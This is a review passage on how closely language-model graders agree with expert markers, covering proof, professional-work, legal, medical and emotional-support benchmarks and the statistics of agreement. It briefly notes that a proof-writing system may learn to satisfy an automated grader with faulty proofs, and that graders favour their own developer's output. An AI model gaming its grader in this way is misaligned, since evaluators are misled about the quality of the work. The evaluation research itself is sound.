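GPT-5's result supports the claim that it was about as accurate as one expert. The comparison is roughly fair because most proofs in the corpus have only one expert's verdict, so GPT-5 was compared with much the same standard as a second expert would be. If 5% of the experts' verdicts were wrong and GPT-5's errors were unrelated to them, its true accuracy was about 94%. The majority verdict of five GPT-5 runs matched 90.8% of the experts' verdicts, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 95% under the same assumptions.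 With 292 proofs, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the data can't show whether GPT-5 or an expert is more accurate. The accuracy estimates would be too high if GPT-5 and the experts tended to miss the same errors.

The experts' verdicts were not entirely independent of language models, because after the first several hundred proofs the experts could see a list of possible errors from o4-mini, though not a verdict. The lists probably had little influence, since Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often o4-mini agreed with the experts after the lists were introduced.

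The 83.8% accuracy of o4-mini on these proofs is compatible with its doubling the average score on the USAMO. On the USAMO it gave an average of 4.8 points too many out of 42, or 11% of the available points, as would happen if it gave full marks to one worthless proof in nine. Nearly all the USAMO proofs were bad, so almost any error would raise the score. Where good and bad proofs are more evenly mixed, some errors cancel out.

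Of the four models compared, all but Qwen3 were also least accurate when grading their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly graded 91.6% of o3's proofs but 79.4% of its own, while o3 correctly graded 85.9% of Gemini's proofs and 76.9% of its own.

### Averages and single proofs in IMO-Bench

The two tests of automated graders in Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench seem to give conflicting results (Luong, Hwang et al., *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

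ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines in its prompt, marked 840 solutions that experts had already marked. The solutions were 14 models' attempts at 60 problems. Luong and colleagues compared the average mark it gave each model with the experts' average, and found a correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

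For the other test, IMO-GradingBench, five models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. They saw neither a reference solution nor grading guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the experts 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44.3% of the time. Guessing would match the experts about 25% of the time, because the categories were roughly equal in size. When the categories were converted to points, o3's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 1.4 out of 7.

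Much of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose the systems' true average marks have a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the grader's mark on a single proof has a random error with a standard deviation of $e$ points. If each system submits $n$ proofs, the errors partly cancel in its average, and the correlation between the grader's averages and the true ones is about

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2/n}}$$

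With $s = 1$, $e = 2$ and $n = 30$, the correlation is 0.94. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the grader is more than a point off on about 62% of proofs. Such a grader is good for ranking systems but unreliable for checking whether a particular proof is right.

The correlation also depends on how much the systems differ. If $s$ were 0.65 instead of 1, the same grader would have a correlation of 0.87. Luong and colleagues found the same correlation for 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems on the advanced problems. Those systems may have been more alike than the public models, but ProofAutoGrader may also have marked them less accurately.

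Averaging removes only random errors. If a grader preferred one developer's solutions, as o4-mini did, that bias would remain however many proofs each system submitted. ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional proofs, so a system that often writes such proofs would get a misleading average. Luong and colleagues used experts for all their main results and recommend ProofAutoGrader only as an addition to human checking. Their main results, like those of *Proof or Bluff?*, don't include how closely the experts agreed with each other.

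### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

ProofAutoGrader had another advantage over the models in IMO-GradingBench because it was given a reference solution and guidelines. Ma and colleagues measured how much such material helps. Their five experts marked 435 proofs by three models, using a marking scheme for each of 145 competition problems. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

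A reference solution is a complete, correct proof. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the flaws that lose them. The scheme for one USAMO problem awards two points for noticing that two of the polynomials in the argument must share a zero coefficient, and limits the total to five if the proof of a later lemma is faulty. The table gives the share of proofs on which each grader came within one point of the experts and, in brackets, how many points too high or too low it marked on average.

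| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50% (+0.9) | 65% (+0.5) | 73% (−0.4) | 77% (0.0) |
| GPT-5 | 47% (+1.0) | 57% (+0.8) | 75% (−0.2) | 73% (+0.3) |
| o4-mini | 50% (+1.6) | 61% (+1.0) | 70% (+0.3) | 68% (+0.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% (+1.5) | 40% (+1.3) | 70% (+0.2) | 63% (+0.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% (+2.6) | 30% (+2.5) | 69% (+0.4) | 66% (+0.7) |
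| GPT-4o | 32% (+2.6) | 36% (+1.9) | 50% (+1.0) | 40% (+1.8) |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading and made Gemini's and GPT-4o's noticeably worse.

Ma and colleagues think that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme can't tell how far an incomplete proof has got. Without either, o3 marked proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. It marked proofs that the experts had given 5 to 7 points lower than it did when it had the documents, so its marks bunched towards the middle. A reference solution shows the main steps, but only the marking scheme gives their value in points.

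In the Open Proof Corpus, adding a reference solution changed the graders' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and Dekoninck and colleagues call the gains small and non-significant. This may be because the graders only marked proofs as correct or incorrect, which requires looking for an error but not deciding how many points the rest of the proof deserves.

A marking scheme helps partly by giving the model the experts' conventions rather than by improving its mathematics. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used, its marks were less accurate. Generated schemes can still help, though. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had models derive a rubric for each problem from reference solutions and then mark in several steps, which brought their marks closer to those of human graders.

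The table also helps separate the two explanations for IMO-Bench's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro with both documents is essentially ProofAutoGrader, and it came within one point of the experts on only 63% of individual proofs. Averaging must therefore account for much of ProofAutoGrader's high correlation with experts on IMO-Bench.

The best grader took the median of five o3 runs, each given both documents. Its score was within one point of the experts' score on 77.7% of the proofs, about ten percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. It tended to give too many points when a proof followed the structure of the marking scheme but its central claim was false. It was still useful for choosing between proofs. When it chose one of 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices.

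### Graders in 2026

By late 2026, automated graders were a reasonable substitute for one expert when sorting ordinary competition proofs into correct and incorrect, but not when awarding points. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight models agreed with experts on pass or fail as often as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost. The best-performing model varied between samples and benchmarks.

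The hardest recent test of how well automated graders award points is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It used 48 flawed solutions, made by planting errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Agreement between two experts' marks for these solutions, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76. Every automated grader in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a kappa of 0.45 when given both documents and awarded an average of 1.4 points too many.

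The planted errors probably make this test harder than marking ordinary proofs written by language models, because the rest of each proof is sound. But stronger models may make errors that are similarly isolated. Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system whose six proofs earned 30 of 42 points from the official graders at IMO 2026, with full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two. Two panels of models also graded the proofs, without a reference solution or marking scheme. One panel consisted of NVIDIA's own Nemotron models and the other of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Both put the total at about 32. The extra points all came from the two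 weak proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot" of automated graders. That is a strong conclusion to draw from about one extra point per proof, particularly since the Nemotron panel had not accepted either proof as complete.

A clearer failure occurred on the team's 30 practice problems. The Nemotron panel accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks, and 25 proofs passed. The second panel gave full marks to 23 of them, 6 points to one and 0 to another. A counterexample disproved the answer claimed in the proof that scored 0. Eight judgments from a third Nemotron model had also given that proof full marks, so more votes from related models would not have caught the mistake. These figures compare automated graders with each other, so they can't show how many errors both panels missed.

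Researchers still use experts for important results. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, marked solutions to USAMO 2026 with a panel of three models and a detailed rubric for each problem. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand. The reviewers could read the panel's explanations. This saved time, but it means their marks are not an independent check on the panel.

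Expert marking is particularly useful when a system revises its proofs in response to automated feedback, because the system may learn to satisfy the grader without proving the claim. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a proof-writing system built from existing models. Experts re-marked two full runs of the system, each using a different Gemini model. The researchers treat a gap between the automated and expert marks as a possible sign that the system has learned to satisfy the grader with faulty proofs.

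## Legal, counselling and other professional work

Experts who disagree about a contract, a budget or advice to a client often can't settle the matter by pointing to a faulty step, as mathematicians can with a proof. Two competent professionals may prefer different versions of the same report because one cares more about detail and the other about layout. In much of this work, the rate at which experts agree with each other is therefore a low standard for an automated grader to meet, and small samples make that rate uncertain.

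### Deliverables from 44 occupations

In GDPval, experts see a request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a professional. They rank the deliverables, which include slide decks, spreadsheets and design drawings. The automated grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, makes the same comparison between the model's deliverable and the professional's.

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the model's deliverable was better, 0 if the professional's was better and 0.5 for a tie. If an expert's verdict is $H$ and the grader's is $A$, their agreement on that deliverable is

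$$1 - |H - A|$$

Identical verdicts count as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie paired with a preference as half. Over three runs of the grader, agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and an expert and 70.8% between two experts. The comparison is fair in that both figures measure agreement with an individual expert.

Neither figure is corrected for chance. The paper argues that Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, but both have versions for ordered scores. A correction would matter because the professional's work usually won. Experts preferred the model's deliverable in 12.5% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6%. For these five models, a grader that always chose the professional's deliverable would have agreed with the experts about 67%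 of the time, give or take a few points for ties, which is about as often as the actual grader did.

Two graders who picked winners at random, but in the right proportions for each model, would agree roughly 59% of the time. The experts exceeded that by about 12 percentage points and the automated grader by about 7. On this rough estimate, the five-point gap between them is large compared with how far either exceeded chance.

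Agreement also varied between models and was highest for the less capable ones, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's and seldom won. The grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from companies other than OpenAI and did worse on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own output. The grader is therefore least reliable for checking whether a new OpenAI model is better than the last, which is one of its most obvious uses.

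The models have since improved a lot. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at the ICLR conference in 2026, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of its comparisons with professionals. On their poster, they still called the grader experimental. The 66% agreement in the original paper was measured on work by weaker models, so it is a poor guide to how well the grader would judge the best current work.

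The agreement figures exclude runs with system errors or no valid score. They also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not mark them reliably. It had no internet access, so it couldn't check tasks such as finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It also handled sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts made some documents look different from what a person would see.

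A verdict on which deliverable is better also doesn't show how bad the worse one is. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better. A grader could recognise most of the slightly weaker reports and miss the dangerous ones with almost no effect on its agreement rate. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparisons and don't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

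### German case solutions

Marks for German law exams vary widely between examiners. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

The reviewers disagreed about as much in BenGER, where the three blind reviews of a solution typically spanned 23.9 points on a 100-point scale with a pass mark of 50. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the mean of the three reviews by an average of 10.8 points. If the reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would differ from that mean by about 13 points on average. So over all 45 solutions, the grader was probably at least as close to the reviewers as another reviewer would have been.

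The grader's average mark was also within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, so it wasn't generally too strict or too lenient. Even so, it failed one version of the alternative annotator test, which is used to judge whether a model can stand in for a human marker.

That version used the case author's mark as the standard. For each of the five blind reviewers, the test compared how far the reviewer's and the grader's marks were from the case author's. To pass, the grader needs a winning rate of at least 0.50, which means matching or beating at least half the reviewers, within a tolerance of 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.60 on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but 0.00 on those written by AI systems alone. Nagl and colleagues call the tolerance of 0.20 stricter than the 0.15 they used elsewhere, but a larger tolerance makes the test easier to pass.

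A grader can fail this way and still have an average difference near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the standard marks for four solutions are 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a grader gives them 55, 35, 75 and 55. Both sets average 55, but every one of the grader's marks is off by 15 points. A reviewer who always marks 5 points too high has a worse average difference but is much closer on each solution. The test looks at solutions individually, so the reviewer beats the grader on all four.

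The two results also use different solutions and standards. The difference of 0.01 points is based on the blind reviewers' marks for all 45 solutions, while the winning rate of 0.00 is based on the case authors' marks for the 15 AI-written ones. A grader that marked those 15 solutions 4 points too high and the other 30 solutions 2 points too low would have an overall difference of zero.

The failure is weak evidence of a real problem, though. The 15 AI-written solutions each received three reviews, divided among five reviewers, so each reviewer marked an average of nine, compared with 18 human-written solutions. With half as much data, the grader was more likely to fail even if its marks were equally good. The passes are just as uncertain. With five reviewers, the winning rate can only change in steps of 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval around the main grader's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to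 0.95.

Other results also suggest that the grader was worse on AI-written solutions. The correlation between its overall marks and the reviewers' was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.64 for AI-written ones. For the part of the mark given for a correct result, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.62. With 30 solutions in one group and 15 in the other, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

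If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that the grader is given a reference solution. Nagl and colleagues found that the grader and reviewers disagreed mostly over presentation and over results reached by different reasoning from the reference. If AI systems depart from the reference reasoning more often than students do, the grader would make more mistakes on the AI systems' work.

Nagl and colleagues tried five other models as graders. With the blind reviewers as the standard, Claude Opus 4.7 also reached a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.40 and the two open-weight models 0.20 or less. Still, all six graders ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the main grader and the others. This agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, and all six had lower winning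 rates on AI-written solutions than on human-written ones.

Lawyers' time would be better spent reviewing 50 to 100 AI-written solutions, the kind the grader mostly marks, than reviewing more student work.

### Finance and law by criterion

Like HealthBench, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) grades answers one criterion at a time, and it calculates scores with the same formula. It has 1,100 questions about finance and law, such as how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions also wrote the rubrics, which have 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

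To choose a grader, the team had two experts mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks against every criterion. Each expert would have given around 3,500 marks, based on the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria per task. Three models marked the same answers.

| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
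| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

This is one of the fairer designs in the field because the team compared each model with the two experts separately and averaged the results. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, which suggests that they agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse on both measures. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

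The answers in the check also came from two of the strongest models of the time, and these are the kind of answers the benchmark has to grade. GDPval's average, by contrast, included comparisons with GPT-4o that experts could usually decide easily.

The figures combine finance and law, so o4-mini could be good at grading one and poor at the other. They also combine answers by GPT-5 and Claude, so it is unclear whether o4-mini, an OpenAI model, was more lenient with GPT-5, which is at or near the top of the benchmark's rankings. And o4-mini may be too strict, like the graders in JHealthBench-L that had good macro F1 scores.

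Akyürek and colleagues note that their macro F1 scores are higher than HealthBench's. The difference may partly reflect how often answers met the criteria in each benchmark. Their criteria may also have been easier to mark than HealthBench's. The professionals who wrote them were told to test one thing per criterion and to word it so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it, but they didn't always do so. One criterion in the liquidity example gives 10 points only if the answer states all four steps in a list. Dixit and Hosseini split up similar combined criteria in HealthBench Professional.

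The paper also reports 93.9% agreement between experts in a separate check of its rubrics. Other experts read the criteria and judged whether they were accurate, relevant and well constructed. The result is good evidence for the quality of the rubrics, but it doesn't measure agreement on grading, because nobody marked an answer in that check.

*ProfBench* (2025) covers consulting, finance, chemistry and physics. Professionals with an MBA, a PhD or equivalent experience wrote its criteria, and the benchmark has more than 7,000 answer-criterion pairs. It tests over 40 models, both on the tasks and as graders, and proposes ways to reduce graders' bias towards particular developers. PRBench's check compared only three possible graders and was not designed to find this bias.

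### Diet and mental health advice

The least favourable result in this group comes from GPT-4, one of the older graders. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs of answers, with and without an instruction to act as an expert. Ten members of the public per field also took part.

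| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance, while the experts agreed with each other moderately well.

The sample seems to have been even smaller than it sounds, because all of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%. That would be the case if each of the 25 questions counted once, presumably with the experts' majority choice as the standard. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one question per field. The more detailed results rest on even fewer questions. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its agreement with psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, which would be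 a difference of three questions out of ten.

If the standard was a majority vote, the table also understates the gap between GPT-4 and the experts. Experts who agree with each other 75% of the time would each match the majority on about 85% of questions, assuming independent errors, so the gap between GPT-4 and a dietitian would be about 21 percentage points instead of 11.

The finding that GPT-4 agreed more with the public than with experts is uncertain. The paper reports p < 0.0001, but if each question counted once, the difference between agreeing with the public on 20 of 25 questions and with experts on 16 of 25 would not be significant. A test that counts every person's vote separately could produce such a p-value, but ten votes on the same pair of answers aren't independent evidence about how GPT-4 would do on new questions.

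In the written explanations, Szymanski and colleagues found that experts rejected answers for misleading or harmful advice that GPT-4 didn't mention. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often preferred short answers because too much information could confuse or worry a client.

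### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked graders about particular behaviours, instead of overall quality, in replies to people who describe something upsetting. A friendly reply can comfort someone while agreeing that, say, a colleague meant to humiliate them, which may make the situation worse if the colleague didn't.

Working with a clinical psychologist, the team defined nine behaviours and grouped them into three factors: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own interpretation or moral judgment. A grader decides whether each behaviour is present and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, graded about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to posts on Reddit.

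Two raters with clinical training independently marked 60 of the replies without seeing the models' marks. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa. The last column is a rough estimate of how closely a third clinical rater would agree with the average of the first two. The estimate is $\kappa / \sqrt{(1+\kappa)/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the kappa between the first two raters, and it assumes that weighted kappa behaves like a correlation.

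| Factor | Rater with rater | Qwen with raters' average | Claude with raters' average | Third rater with average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

On endorsing, both models agreed with the raters' average far better than the raters agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models outperformed people, because averaging removes some of each rater's error. The estimate in the last column allows for that, and it still puts the models ahead of the raters on endorsing, but behind them on soothing and slightly behind on reframing.

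The lead on endorsing is very uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for the two raters' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so a third rater's kappa with their average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.71. The 60 replies also answered only 20 posts, three per post. The team used Qwen's own scores to select replies with both low and high levels of endorsement. This was sensible because endorsement is fairly uncommon, but a sample with more extreme cases tends to produce higher kappas than ordinary replies would.

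The study also recruited 94 members of the public. The models agreed much better with the clinical raters than with the public, which is nearly the reverse of the result in the diet and mental health study. Qwen's kappa with the public's average rating was about 0.40 on all three factors. This is partly because members of the public agreed poorly with each other, and no grader can closely match such noisy ratings. The public also missed real cases, with a majority detecting only 18 of the 30 in which both clinical raters had marked a form of endorsement as present.

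Two differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Chi and colleagues gave their graders definitions of specific behaviours, while Szymanski and colleagues mostly asked which answer was better. The graders in the 2026 study were also several generations newer than GPT-4. Running a current model on the original 50 questions would help separate the two explanations.

Chi and colleagues used the grades to compare replies written in the role of a friend or a therapist with replies written without a role. The friend's replies contained 0.21 standard deviations more endorsement, and the therapist's contained 0.10 less. With thousands of replies, random errors in the grades hardly affect such averages, and the differences were in the same direction with both graders. A bias could matter more, because the differences are small. If both models slightly overestimated endorsement in informal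 language, the friend's replies would score higher even if they contained no more of it. The kappas combine replies in all the roles, so they can't rule this out.

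## Does matching expert–expert agreement show that a grader is good enough?

Several of the studies above conclude that a grader is good enough because it agrees with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. The table lists the main comparisons by statistic, and its last column gives the standard the grader was compared with. The expert–expert figures compare individuals unless otherwise noted.

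| Statistic | Study and output | Grader with experts | Experts with each other | Standard for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Zheng and colleagues: chat replies | 85% | 81% | one person |
| Raw agreement | Patwardhan and colleagues: professional work | 66% | 71% | one expert |
| Raw agreement | Artiles and colleagues: research reports | 68% | 58% | one expert |
| Raw agreement | Szymanski and colleagues: diet advice | 64% | 75% | probably a majority |
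| Raw agreement | Szymanski and colleagues: mental health advice | 60% | 72% | probably a majority |
| Raw agreement | Dekoninck and colleagues: proofs, correct or not | 89% | 90% | mostly one expert |
| Raw agreement | Luong and colleagues: proofs, four categories | 54% | missing | expert marks |
| Agreement within a tolerance | Ma and colleagues: proofs | 78% | 88% | expert marks |
| Agreement within a tolerance | Buckley and colleagues: five clinical tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28–91% | 67–95% | agreed or average score |
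| Kappa | Hisada and colleagues: Japanese consultations | 0.70 | 0.51 | settled label |
| Kappa | Akyürek and colleagues: finance and law | 0.60 | 0.59 | one expert |
| Kappa | *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*: facts in clinical summaries | 0.81 | 0.67 (one with a majority) | majority of seven |
| Kappa | Huang and colleagues: recall of formulas | 0.77 | 0.76 | majority of five |
| Kappa | Huang and colleagues: validity of formulas | 0.82 | 0.87 | majority of five |
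| Weighted kappa | Huang and colleagues: structure of formulas | 0.84 | 0.84 | majority of five |
| Weighted kappa | Chi and colleagues: soothing, reframing, endorsing | 0.67, 0.71, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.69, 0.40 | average of two |
| Weighted kappa | Ospanov and colleagues: flawed proofs | below 0.70 | 0.76 | expert marks |
| Weighted kappa | *PseudoBench*: pseudoscientific reports | 0.81–0.92 | missing | one person |
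| Macro F1 | Agnoli and colleagues: HealthBench | 0.71 | 0.68 | one physician |
| Macro F1 | Zheng, Li and colleagues: Chinese cases, GPT-5.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | one physician |
| Macro F1 | Hisada and colleagues: Japanese consultations | 0.85 | 0.76 | settled label |
| Macro F1 | Akyürek and colleagues: finance and law | 0.80 | 0.81 | one expert |
| F1 | Starace and colleagues: replications | 0.83 | missing | expert marks |
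| ICC | Croxford and colleagues: record summaries | 0.82 | 0.87 (reliability of an average) | physicians' median |
| ICC | Bedi and colleagues: notes and answers | 0.47 | 0.43 | clinicians' average |
| Correlation | Chen, Li and colleagues: intake notes | 0.66–0.86 | missing | physicians' scores |
| Correlation | Luong and colleagues: average marks of whole systems | 0.93–0.96 | missing | experts' averages |
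| Rank correlation | Kuroki and colleagues: predictions in chemistry, averages of ten agents | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.94 | each of two experts |

In studies that report both grader–expert and expert–expert agreement, grader–expert agreement is higher about half the time. Its three largest leads in kappa are for endorsing in the emotional support study, the Japanese consultations and the clinical summaries. In all three, the grader was compared with an average, a settled label or a majority. When the grader is compared with one expert, the two figures are mostly within five points of each other.

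Even recent models can agree poorly with experts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI tools using both specialists and automated graders on the same clinical questions. The graders' average rank correlation with the specialists (Kendall's tau) was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.467 means that two rankings order about 73% of pairs the same way, and a tau of −0.200 means 40%. GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing, so its agreement is poor however often specialists agree with each other. Whether Gemini's 73% is poor depends on how often two specialists would agree.

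### The pooled medical figures

In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues collected grader–expert agreement for three common statistics.

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians are on different scales, so they don't show that graders do best on raw agreement and worst on correlation. With two equally common marks, a kappa of 0.78 requires raw agreement of 89%, so the median kappa reflects closer agreement than the median raw figure, even though the number is lower. Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible marks. The lowest figure, 66%, came from a task with four marks, where chance produces fewer matches than with two.

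One reviewed study had raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. A dominant mark isn't needed to explain this gap, because 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.60 when two marks are equally common. Li and colleagues, however, take the gap as a sign of how much kappa can fall when one mark dominates.

Kappa cannot be calculated when both raters give every output the same mark. For *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, clinicians and a grader checked outputs for invented content. They agreed in 30 of 30 comparisons because both passed every output. Expected chance agreement was therefore also 100%, which makes the formula for kappa divide zero by zero. The 100% raw agreement is no evidence that the grader would notice an invented finding.

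Selective reporting could also make the medians too high. At most 36 of the 134 studies contributed to the medians, and teams have less reason to publish poor results. If 11 validations had kappas spaced evenly from 0.40 to 0.90, their median would be 0.65. If the four below 0.60 went unpublished, the median of the rest would be 0.75. A team can also revise its prompt until agreement on the validation sample looks good and then report that agreement.

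Choosing one figure from each study has a similar effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 on altered versions of the concepts. The second figure is far outside the pooled range, so it can't be among the ten. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a single estimate of how well graders perform. The medians also have no expert–expert figures beside them, so they can't show whether the typical grader agreed with experts as often as experts agreed with each other.

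### From agreement to accuracy

Two experts who are each right on 85% of the items, with independent errors, agree on only 74.5%. The same reasoning applies to a grader and an expert. Suppose every item has a correct mark, either met or not met, and the expert is right on a share $q$ of the items and the grader on a share $g$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

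$$A = gq + (1-g)(1-q)$$

The table applies this to graders of different accuracy, each compared with an expert who is right 85% of the time.

| Grader's errors | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 7.5% | 80% |
| 15% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% (coin tosses) | 50% |

If two experts are each right on 85% of yes-or-no judgments and make their errors independently, they will agree 74.5% of the time. A grader that agrees with an expert at that same rate makes as many errors as one expert. A perfect grader would agree with an expert only 85% of the time, because the expert would be wrong on the other 15%.

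A grader can therefore agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Disagreement between physicians does limit performance in HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas write, but the limit is higher than the physicians' rate of agreement with each other. They agree about 78% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87% each, so a perfect grader would agree with a physician 87% of the time.

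Small gaps in agreement can also hide larger gaps in accuracy. Solving the formula for the grader's accuracy gives

$$g = \frac{A + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer, and ignoring ties, an expert would be wrong about 18% of the time and the grader about 26%. The five-point gap in agreement would then mean that the grader makes nearly 50% more errors than an expert.

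The formula is less useful when experts barely agree. Artiles and colleagues' experts agreed on 58% of comparisons between research reports, which is what we would expect from two people who were each wrong 30% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with such experts on 70% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 reached 68%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 54% to 80%. The lower end corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, and the upper end is above the 70% expected of a perfect grader, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5.5 is a mediocre grader or an excellent one.

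Some researchers treat the level of agreement between humans as a target that a grader should not exceed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a grader as "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The graders that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. If the two possible marks were equally common and the humans' errors were independent, a perfect grader would have a kappa of about 0.9 and would fail. The rule is reasonable for finding models that mark like a typical person, but it doesn't identify the most accurate ones.

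### Errors that graders share with experts

All these estimates assume that the grader's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If they aren't, what matters is the share of items that both get wrong. Let the expert's error rate be $e_x$, the grader's $e_g$ and the share of items that both get wrong $s$. With two possible marks, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$A = 1 - e_x - e_g + 2s$$

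If a grader and an expert are each wrong on 15% of the items, and the grader shares half of the expert's errors, then both are wrong on 7.5% of the items ($s = 0.075$). They agree on 85%, as often as a perfect grader would agree with that expert. Even a grader that is wrong on 25% of the items can appear equal to an expert. If it shares slightly less than half of the expert's errors, it agrees with the expert on 74.5% of the items, as often as two experts would if each were wrong on 15% and their errors were independent.

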